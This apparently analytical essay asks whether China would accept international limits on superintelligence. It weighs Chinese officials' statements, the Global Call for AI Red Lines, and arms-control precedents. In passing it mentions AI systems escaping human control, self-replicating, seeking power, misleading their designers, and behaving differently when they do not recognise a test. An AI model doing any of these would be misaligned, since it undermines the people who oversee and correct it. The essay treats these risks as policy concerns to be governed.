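MIRI's April edition had eleven entries. In July, MIRI added Xi's Shanghai speech and a discussion held by Senator Bernie Sanders, and removed a passage from The Economist about a July 2024 meeting of the Party's central committee. The meeting's official report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and called for AI safety monitoring. The Economist read this as Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took the pessimists seriously. A magazine's interpretation of a report is weaker evidence than Xi's own words, but the Party wrote the report mainly for its own officials, so by Logogram's reasoning MIRI removed one of its better entries.

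Both editions also omit a statement that would have helped MIRI's case. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), printed an interview in which Zeng said it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into a danger it could not escape. He wanted an international body able to enforce its decisions. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) later presented the interview in English under the words "Better slow than sorry". Few statements by a prominent Chinese scientist come closer to what the campaigners want. However, Zeng said developed countries with advanced technology had a special responsibility, and his interviewer complained that some of them were going as fast as they could.

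### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi at the Sanders discussion

At the end of April 2026 Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to discuss AI risk on Capitol Hill with Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. MIRI quotes one sentence from each Chinese guest. Zeng said that there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough, and Xue said that international efforts were fragmented. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* makes the limits of each man's position clearer.

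Zeng summed up a statement on superintelligence that he shared with Xue and Tegmark as "we should stop superintelligence". He wants the stop to be temporary, and hopes that scientists will eventually build a "super altruistic" AI that lives alongside humans and other animals. Citing the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, he argued that it may be impossible to guarantee mathematically that an AI is safe, and that developers should make their systems as safe as they can "before we move up". A Chinese negotiator who agreed with him might accept weaker evidence of safety than Tegmark would before lifting a ban.

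Sanders asked Xue what China was doing to regulate the risks. Xue said it was "trying to balance between innovation and safety". Officials write rules quickly and correct them later, work with companies to identify risks, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He listed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, the rules on generative AI, and voluntary commitments by Chinese companies. None of these limits how capable a model may become.

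Xue wanted the US and China to work in "safe zones" such as shared safety standards and protocols, and he thought the story of a race between them was inaccurate. Neither he nor Zeng said that Beijing would accept a treaty, and neither had the authority to commit it to one. Both have served on a committee that wrote principles for governing AI in China, so their opinions probably reach officials.

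The American reaction was not encouraging. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

### The Qiushi article

A much stronger warning came from inside the Party on 16 November 2026, in its theoretical journal, Qiushi. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) claimed that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an intelligence explosion (usually a rapid process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

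Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post also reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the article may represent the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), so the editors, at least, were content with it.

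The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing blames repeated rounds of export controls by "certain countries" for damaging the trust that cooperation needs.

The remedies, which the website reissued in Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), are mild. The article recommends that governments draw red lines for safety while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, and that each country choose its own form of regulation. Cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The article does not define the red lines or call for anyone to slow down. Starting with disaster relief may be a sensible way to build trust over many years, but it is poorly suited to a danger that might arrive soon.

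Other Party writers are less worried. In June 2026 Red Flag Manuscript, a Party journal that appears on the same website, published Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"). Yang called panic about machines replacing humans a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and wanted China to move from following to leading. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention extinction. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Chen's greatest concern was that deepfakes and influence operations would damage social stability, followed by cyberthreats.

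The Qiushi article shows that a Party writer can discuss human extinction in the Party's leading journal, which is good evidence of concern. But the article is weak evidence about policy, because it recommends little and the security minister has different priorities.

### What Chinese planners and companies say they want

Chinese plans for building AI are more specific than the proposals for limiting it. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 treats AGI as a separate goal from general-purpose large models, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. In 2017, outsiders could still read the Chinese term for AGI as meaning general-purpose AI. If Tegmark is right that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, a ban on superintelligence would conflict with a goal in China's national plan.

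In 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, told its annual conference that AI would advance beyond AGI towards a superintelligence that surpasses humans and can improve itself. ChinaTalk (2025) called this the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict a future that would need a lot of it.

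Chinese laboratories also openly want AI that helps to improve itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, an AI company in Beijing, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The Global Call's suggested red line on self-improvement would allow such work if humans authorised it, but the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would be more likely to affect it.

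Wu may be unusual in looking beyond AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect human-level AI but do not take superintelligence seriously. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, fits this description. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he described AGI as AI that matches average human performance across a wide range of abilities. In Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), he expected any superintelligence that arrived by 2030 to surpass humans only in some respects. ChinaTalk likewise finds that Chinese scientists who favour self-improvement do not picture a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software.

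This could make a ban on superintelligence easier to sign, since a company gives up little by renouncing something it does not expect to build. But people who do not expect superintelligence also have little reason to fear it. They might agree to a ban but refuse the inspections and training limits that would make it work, because those would hold back the AGI they do want.

Competition also pushes people who have misgivings to carry on. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that AI would soon match him at his own speciality, and that other companies would build such AI even if he delayed DeepSeek. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found overwhelming support for him on Chinese technology forums. Liu was worried about jobs and corporate power rather than extinction, but he used the same reasoning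 as the China objection, with an American company as the rival.

### From concern to willingness, and from willingness to compliance

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has expressed concern about AI without showing that he would accept limits on its capability. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but by 2025 he was arguing for building stronger shields rather than blunting the spear. According to Logogram, his academy produces little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory runs one of China's largest safety research programmes. This makes Zhou's concern more credible than Huang's, but funding safety research is a much smaller step than accepting a limit on capability.

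China's willingness also depends on what it would have to sign. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, want global cooperation on AI safety but reject nuclear arms control as the model for it. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy", 2025), they argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its properties and effects, and that a Cold War picture of two rival powers leaves out everyone else. When Li Qiang or Xi asks for a global framework, he may mean something closer to what Su and Jia want than to a treaty with caps and inspectors.

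Statements are weak evidence of willingness because they are so easy to make. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept a serious limit. A government that would accept one might make speeches like Xi's 95% of the time, and a government that would not might still make them 80% of the time to look responsible. Hearing the speech should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 34%. More speeches would add even less, since officials repeat one another.

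Suppose Beijing put an enforceable cap on its own largest training runs. If a willing government would do this half the time and an unwilling one 2% of the time, the observer's estimate that Beijing is willing should rise from 30% to about 91%. Without a cap, it should fall to about 18%. These figures are invented, but a cap is stronger evidence than a speech whenever an unwilling government would find the speech easy and the cap hard to accept.

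None of the statements bears much on compliance. A minister who sincerely fears losing control of AI might still approve a secret programme if he thought the Americans had one.

### Conduct that would be stronger evidence

Several kinds of conduct would cost Beijing something, and outsiders could observe most of them.

| What Beijing might do | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
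| Cap or license the largest training runs by law, including those of military laboratories | Leaders will give up some capability for safety | Whether they would keep the cap if America pulled ahead |
| Stop or delay a leading company's training run on safety grounds | Officials will enforce a limit against a national champion | Whether state projects get the same treatment |
| Propose treaty text with numerical limits | Leaders are willing to sign a specific agreement | Whether they would comply |
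| Declare large data centres and admit foreign inspectors | Leaders will let others check on them | What happens at undeclared sites |
| Drop AGI from the next five-year plan | The state has changed its aim | Whether companies would carry on |

Beijing probably isn't held back by a lack of regulatory power. Zeng told Sanders that ten Chinese ministries had recently issued joint rules on AI companions, partly to protect children. A government that can regulate how chatbots behave could also regulate large training runs if it chose to. Its leaders may not think present systems are dangerous enough, or may be unwilling to restrain Chinese companies while American ones carry on. If they are waiting for American restraint, the absence of a domestic cap is weaker evidence of whether they would sign an agreement that bound both countries.

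## The Global Call for AI Red Lines: limits both powers have already accepted

Speeches by Chinese leaders are weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on AI. Limits it has already agreed to are better evidence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* answers the China objection by pointing to several prohibitions that it says both powers have accepted, and to which a treaty would add verification and enforcement.

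Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. In its press release, CeSIA (2025), the French group that runs the campaign with The Future Society, argued that separate national rules could not manage a technology that crosses borders. The campaign therefore puts an international agreement first, whereas Tegmark expects each government to act alone. The call asks for red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers themselves hoped only for a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers by that date, and either would just open the way to negotiations.

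The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. The LessWrong user habryka objected that the central question was what the lines are. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, replied that the campaign's website gives examples, though he agreed that "some red lines are pretty useless". He was referring to a delegate's proposal at the UN Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Leaving the list open probably won the campaign more signatures, but nobody can tell whether China would accept the red lines until someone specifies them.

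The organisers argue that even bitter rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders, so some prohibitions must be acceptable to both. This is plausible, but rivals may accept only prohibitions that require them to give up nothing. The organisers base most of their argument on three existing agreements.

| Agreement | Who agreed | Does it bind them? | Does anyone check? |
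|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Presidents Biden and Xi | No. It is a statement from a meeting | No |
| AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance (November 2021) | The 193 members that UNESCO then had, including China but not the United States | No. It is a recommendation | Members report on themselves |
| Five red lines for the behaviour of AI systems (March 2024) | Chinese and Western scientists | No. They could not commit any government | No |

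Only the nuclear statement is an agreement between the two governments.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima, and each government published it in its own account of the meeting. It shows that China will join the United States in publicly rejecting a specific military use of AI, which partly weakens the claim that China would never sign anything.

Human control of nuclear weapons was an easy limit to accept, because a leader who controls such weapons has no wish to hand that control to a machine, whatever his rival does. Neither country had to dismantle anything or admit inspectors. Biden left office nine weeks later, and his successor could have dropped the commitment without a formal procedure. The principle seems to have survived, since Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved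 in military decisions.

The campaign makes the agreement sound broader than it was. Its example of a red line would forbid states from delegating "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, and it describes this as a principle the United States and China have already agreed to. The two leaders spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not rule out software that decides whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, or that recommends targets to a president who has a few minutes to choose.

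In December 2025 The Future Society held a closed-door meeting of 76 experts in London on red lines. According to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they feared that AI could shorten the time for a nuclear decision until human oversight meant very little. They also thought it would always be difficult to verify whether a person was making a decision or "rubber-stamping" a machine's. A state could therefore formally keep its promise while giving up most of the human oversight the promise was meant to protect.

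Neither power has gone much further on military AI in general. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both declined to join a declaration on its responsible use, although China said in the same context that governing military AI was a challenge common to all humanity.

### UNESCO's recommendation and Chinese surveillance

UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The campaign lists a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states". The United States was not a member at the time of the adoption in 2021. It had left at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026, when the campaign's deadline expires.

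China did adopt the recommendation, so its conduct is a useful test of how much adoption means in practice. Beijing has a reasonable defence on social scoring. Its social credit system consists largely of company records and blacklists of people who have ignored court orders, though foreigners often describe it as a score that AI gives to every citizen. Some cities have tried points schemes, but there is no national score.

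Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, have used a central computer system for mass surveillance. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources to pick out people for investigation. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the system and found that it flagged lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, as suspicious. In August 2022, nine months after UNESCO adopted its text, the UN human rights office described large-scale surveillance in the region in a report that China rejected. Much of the detailed evidence predates the adoption, but nothing suggests that Beijing took down its camera networks in response to the text.

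China's cameras are in plain sight, so this is not the secret cheating that critics of a treaty usually fear. Beijing can say that the cameras are for fighting crime and terrorism, not mass surveillance, and no court or inspector has the authority to overrule it. Outsiders have repeatedly detected the conduct, but China has faced no consequences under the recommendation. Better verification would not have helped, because the recommendation has no agreed definition of mass surveillance and no penalty for it.

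The United States has its own difficulty with this red line. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Department of War restricted the use of its AI for mass surveillance at home and for weapons that act with full autonomy, and early in 2026 the company refused to drop those terms. The campaign cites this as a sign of momentum, but the episode also shows that the American military was unwilling to accept those restrictions from a supplier.

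### The scientists' red lines

The third agreement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton met in Beijing and signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They proposed that no AI system should:

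- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyber attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

These lines address the campaigners' main fear much more directly than the nuclear statement or UNESCO's text does. To enforce them, the scientists proposed that each government register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to world markets for their AI.

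The market condition could answer the China objection even if Beijing isn't afraid of AI, because a government that cared only about exports would still have a reason to comply. The threat of losing foreign customers would work best against a country that depends on them. It would be weaker against China or the United States, which both have huge markets at home, and other countries would have to be willing to do without their products.

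Agreement among scientists shows that technical experts in both countries can agree on wording, which makes negotiating easier. It is not evidence that either government would sign. More than two years later, neither has adopted the five lines as an international commitment.

### What the Chinese signatures show

The call's prominent Chinese signatories include Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. The Chinese organisations that signed include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng heads, and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad).

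People in their positions probably would not have signed if they had expected the authorities to object. The academy in particular has had government backing since it was founded. So the signatures suggest that Beijing tolerates the idea of international red lines, and some of the signatories are well placed to recommend it to officials.

The American signatures show why nobody should infer much more than this. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Nobody takes their signatures as a sign that Washington is ready for a treaty. On 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the launch, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the General Assembly, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards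 at UN General Assembly* (2026). Scientists in China are less free than Americans to contradict their government, so their signatures carry somewhat more weight, but they have no more power to commit their government to a treaty.

Z.ai's signature is more surprising, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign as organisations. It has a precedent from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where the company, then known as Zhipu, joined American and other companies in promising to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The Chinese government did not sign a parallel statement on such thresholds that other governments signed at the summit.

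The company's reported plan for a "fully self-training" model also comes close to unauthorised self-improvement, which the campaign gives as an example of a red line. The plan would not necessarily cross that line, because a manager could authorise the self-improvement by approving the training run. The scientists' wording in Beijing was stricter, because it required human assistance as well as approval, and it covered the creation of new AI systems at least as able as the old one. A model that trained its successor without human help would cross that line even if the company had approved it.

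Whether the red line would restrict anybody depends on which of the two wordings is used. Companies in both countries already use AI to help build AI, and the experts in London said this makes any threshold for self-improvement look arbitrary. Some wanted to ban systems that update their own weights while in use. Others expected companies and governments to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, on the grounds that beating China was in everyone's interest. A red line that Zhipu can sign without changing its plans may be the lowest common denominator that critics would expect.

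### Treaty, national law and inspectors

The organisers propose to enforce red lines at three levels. A treaty would give every country the same rules, so companies could not avoid them by moving abroad. Governments would write the rules into national law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations severely. An international technical body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop standard tests and check independently that systems from any company or country complied.

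China already has some of the regulatory tools it would need to apply red lines at the national level. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that Chinese rules require companies to demonstrate that their chatbots will not produce forbidden content on sensitive topics. These rules set a red line on AI behaviour and put the burden of proof on the developer. Beijing could extend the same method to biological weapons or self-replication without inventing a new kind of regulation.

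National law can restrain companies, but when the state itself runs the surveillance system or the military laboratory, its own regulators are unlikely to stop it, and only the international body could. If that body had the same terms as the IAEA, it would not inspect the programmes that each side worries about most. IAEA inspectors verify that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. China and the United States are both recognised nuclear powers, so the agency inspects only the civilian sites that they choose to offer.

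Inspecting AI systems would also be harder than inspecting nuclear material. The IAEA can weigh uranium and compare the total with a country's records. To find out whether an AI system would help somebody make a weapon, an inspector would need to test how the system itself responds when asked, and the owner may regard it as a military or commercial secret.

### Which red lines an outsider could check

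In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and eight colleagues argue that a good red line should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They acknowledge that several popular candidates don't meet all three criteria. What counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

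The essay on the OECD's site suggests that regulators could make a vague red line more precise by describing behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that definitely is not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This is easier for self-replication, where an AI system either copies itself or does not, than for power-seeking. An AI system that asks for more computing power may be seeking power or simply doing the task it was given.

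Even a clear definition is of little use to an inspector who cannot see the conduct it covers. The campaign's examples vary a great deal in how visible that conduct would be.

| Red line | What an outsider would need | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that pose as humans | An ordinary user account | Very little, if the public can use the product |
| Autonomous self-replication | The model, and isolated computers to test it on | How the model behaves when it does not recognise a test |
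| Help with weapons of mass destruction | The model, and experts who can judge its answers | Versions that a state keeps for itself |
| Unauthorised self-improvement | Records and staff inside the laboratory | Whether a human made a decision or just approved it |
| Mass surveillance | Purchase records, leaked files and witnesses | What the software does with the data |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Access to command systems that no nuclear power would grant | Almost everything |

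Rules for consumer products are the easiest to check, and China has little reason to break them and already imposes some of them at home. The nuclear commitment is the clearest agreement between the two powers but the hardest to check, so each side has to rely on the other not wanting to break it.

Even full access to a model would not settle whether it complies. Suppose testers try a million times to make the model cross a line and never succeed. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three in a million. At a billion public requests a day, that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 violations daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but people who want a model to misbehave search for the rare request that works.

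For this reason the essay on the OECD's site calls for developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross the red lines, just as nuclear plant operators must prove in advance that their plants are safe from accidents. On whether the developers of today's language models could provide such proof, the essay says "probably they cannot", and it acknowledges that they would have to design something safer. Russell and his colleagues ask for similar guarantees.

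This is a problem for the argument that rivals could easily agree. If a red line requires proof in advance, it would keep most of today's leading models off the market in both countries, and neither government is likely to see that as a bare minimum. If passing a test is enough, many governments could sign, but some violations would get through. China's standard for chatbots takes the second approach, even for content the Party considers dangerous. A model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for political jokes, but not for instructions on making a virus.

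### Starting without the great powers

If the United States and China hold back, the organisers would start with a "coalition of the willing". The coalition might draw on countries that already work together on AI through the G7. It would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China. The campaign cites treaties against landmines and nuclear weapons as proof that smaller states can make binding law even when the largest military powers refuse to join.

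How much a coalition could achieve depends on the red line. It could ban chatbots that pose as humans in its own territory, and Chinese and American companies would have to comply to sell there. If enough countries joined, companies might find it cheaper to build one version for everybody. Rules against the sexual exploitation of children could spread the same way.

A coalition cannot do this for loss of control, because a dangerous system could be trained in a country that never joined and would threaten members just as much. The Future Society's own experts called coordination between the United States and China a prerequisite for any universal red line in this area, and thought it hard to secure in the current climate. Campaigners who favor a coalition are therefore putting off the China objection on the most serious danger, in the hope that pressure from other countries will eventually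 persuade both powers to join.

The same experts broadly agreed that working step by step, through government purchasing rules, model laws and existing regulators, was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. Only ten weeks earlier, The Future Society had helped launch a call for an international agreement within fifteen months.

### Progress by November 2026

In its first six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries, and it has been in contact with diplomats from more than 20. It reports that the same six subjects came up independently every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is some evidence that experts agree on what to worry about, though the campaign was involved in all the workshops and does not name the American or Chinese government among those represented.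 The six subjects do not include mass surveillance, which the campaign describes as already prohibited by almost every country.

The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The summit produced a New Delhi Declaration, but the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* says the summits still depend on informal arrangements and the host's choice of topics. CeSIA gave its view in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

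The idea gained support at the UN. In September the human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month 22 leaders, not including those of the United States or China, asked for common standards and possibly a new UN institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

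France, which held the G7 presidency and had made AI safety a priority, offered the campaign its best late chance. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Only six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Bessent took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA complained it was too weak. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes its ambition as laying the foundations for "safe adoption", which falls well short of a prohibition.

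Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Even on that schedule, they would finish almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The last big meeting on The Future Society's list of opportunities for 2026 was the G20 summit hosted by Trump in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

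## Arms-control precedents and China's record of keeping agreements

Campaigners also answer the China objection by pointing out that bitter rivals have made binding agreements before, some at the height of the Cold War. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites precedents including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. China belongs to all four, so it does sign agreements that restrict it. But each has been violated, and what happened next is a better guide to what to expect from an AI treaty than the signatures are.

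### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids most of its members to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The five countries that had tested one before 1967, including China, may keep theirs and have promised only to negotiate towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors check the other members' civilian nuclear programmes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Three of the nine, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but cheated, and the U.S. State Department (2025) repeats its finding that the country was already violating the treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. North Korea has since tested six nuclear weapons. UN sanctions on the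 country remain in place, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

In 2024 the IAEA was still asking Iran about some 30 kilograms of natural uranium, from experiments between 1995 and 2000, that measurement error could not explain. Its inspectors had also found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. These findings did not stop Iran from barring several inspectors or from enriching 182 kilograms of uranium to 60%, for which the State Department saw no credible peaceful purpose. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Nobody could treat China this way, because it has nuclear weapons and a veto at the UN Security Council.

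The NPT is a good precedent for a bargain in which two leading countries restrain everyone else. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby proposed a similar bargain for AI. The United States and China would jointly restrict powerful AI models that anyone can download, and would supply safer AI to countries that accept the rule. The NPT is a poor precedent for leading countries restraining themselves, because the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons for more than half a century. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) reports that the treaty's members also failed to agree on a final document at their 2026 review conference.

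### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, but a government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in the laboratories and factories of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

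In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American experts found this plausible. The West learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. American scientists visited Sverdlovsk that year and established that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

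The hardest case for the campaigners is the Soviet Union, a rival superpower that signed the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it on an enormous scale and got away with it for well over a decade. Their natural reply is that the convention had no means of verification, whereas the AI treaty they want would have one. Verification might also have weakened the motive for cheating. People who worked in the Soviet programme later recalled being told that the Americans were secretly doing the same. The United States had in fact renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, but it had no way to prove this to Moscow.

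However, the strength of this reply depends on how well inspections work. Tanks that grow anthrax for weapons can also grow bacteria for vaccines, so an inspector who found them would still have to work out what they were for. Inspectors would face the same problem with computers that train AI.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has far stronger checks. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has done so.

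The Global Call points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure does not cover undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its air force attacked a town with sarin in 2017. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. Five months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok to poison a former spy in England. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that by 2022 the State Department considered that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to keep their commitments.

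The treaty is still a success because the remaining cheating is small. A few kilograms of nerve agent can kill a dissident but cannot win a war against a major power. If a single hidden project could produce superintelligence, a ban on it would have no such margin for error, because inspectors might find 99% of the world's illegal computing power and still miss that project.

### China and the weapons treaties

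The NPT took effect in 1970, but China did not join until 1992. Before joining, it had reportedly given Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium, which broke no treaty it belonged to. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined, one of its state-owned companies sold Pakistan about 5,000 magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Washington threatened sanctions, and in 1996 Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. American complaints since then have often concerned individual suppliers. Rosa Hernández and Quinn mention three entities in China that the United States sanctioned in 2021 for selling Iran, North Korea and Syria goods that could help them build missiles.

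China was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared its former production sites, and admits inspectors. In recent years the State Department has said that it cannot certify Chinese compliance, because of research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. This is a milder charge than the one against Russia and Syria. American officials also believe China had a biological weapons programme before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, and say they cannot tell whether China eliminated all of it.

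The most serious accusation came in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Both countries signed the treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force.

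The public evidence is a faint tremor of magnitude 2.75, recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur. DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw says it was almost certainly an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In remarks quoted by the Indian newspaper The Tribune, DiNanno alleges that China hid the test by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

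The size of the explosion depends heavily on whether he is right about that. Seismologists often use this formula for underground blasts in hard rock:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 implies a yield of about five tonnes of explosive. But an explosion in a large cavity can produce a signal up to about 70 times weaker, in which case the true yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes. The tremor is therefore consistent with either a modest conventional blast or a concealed nuclear test.

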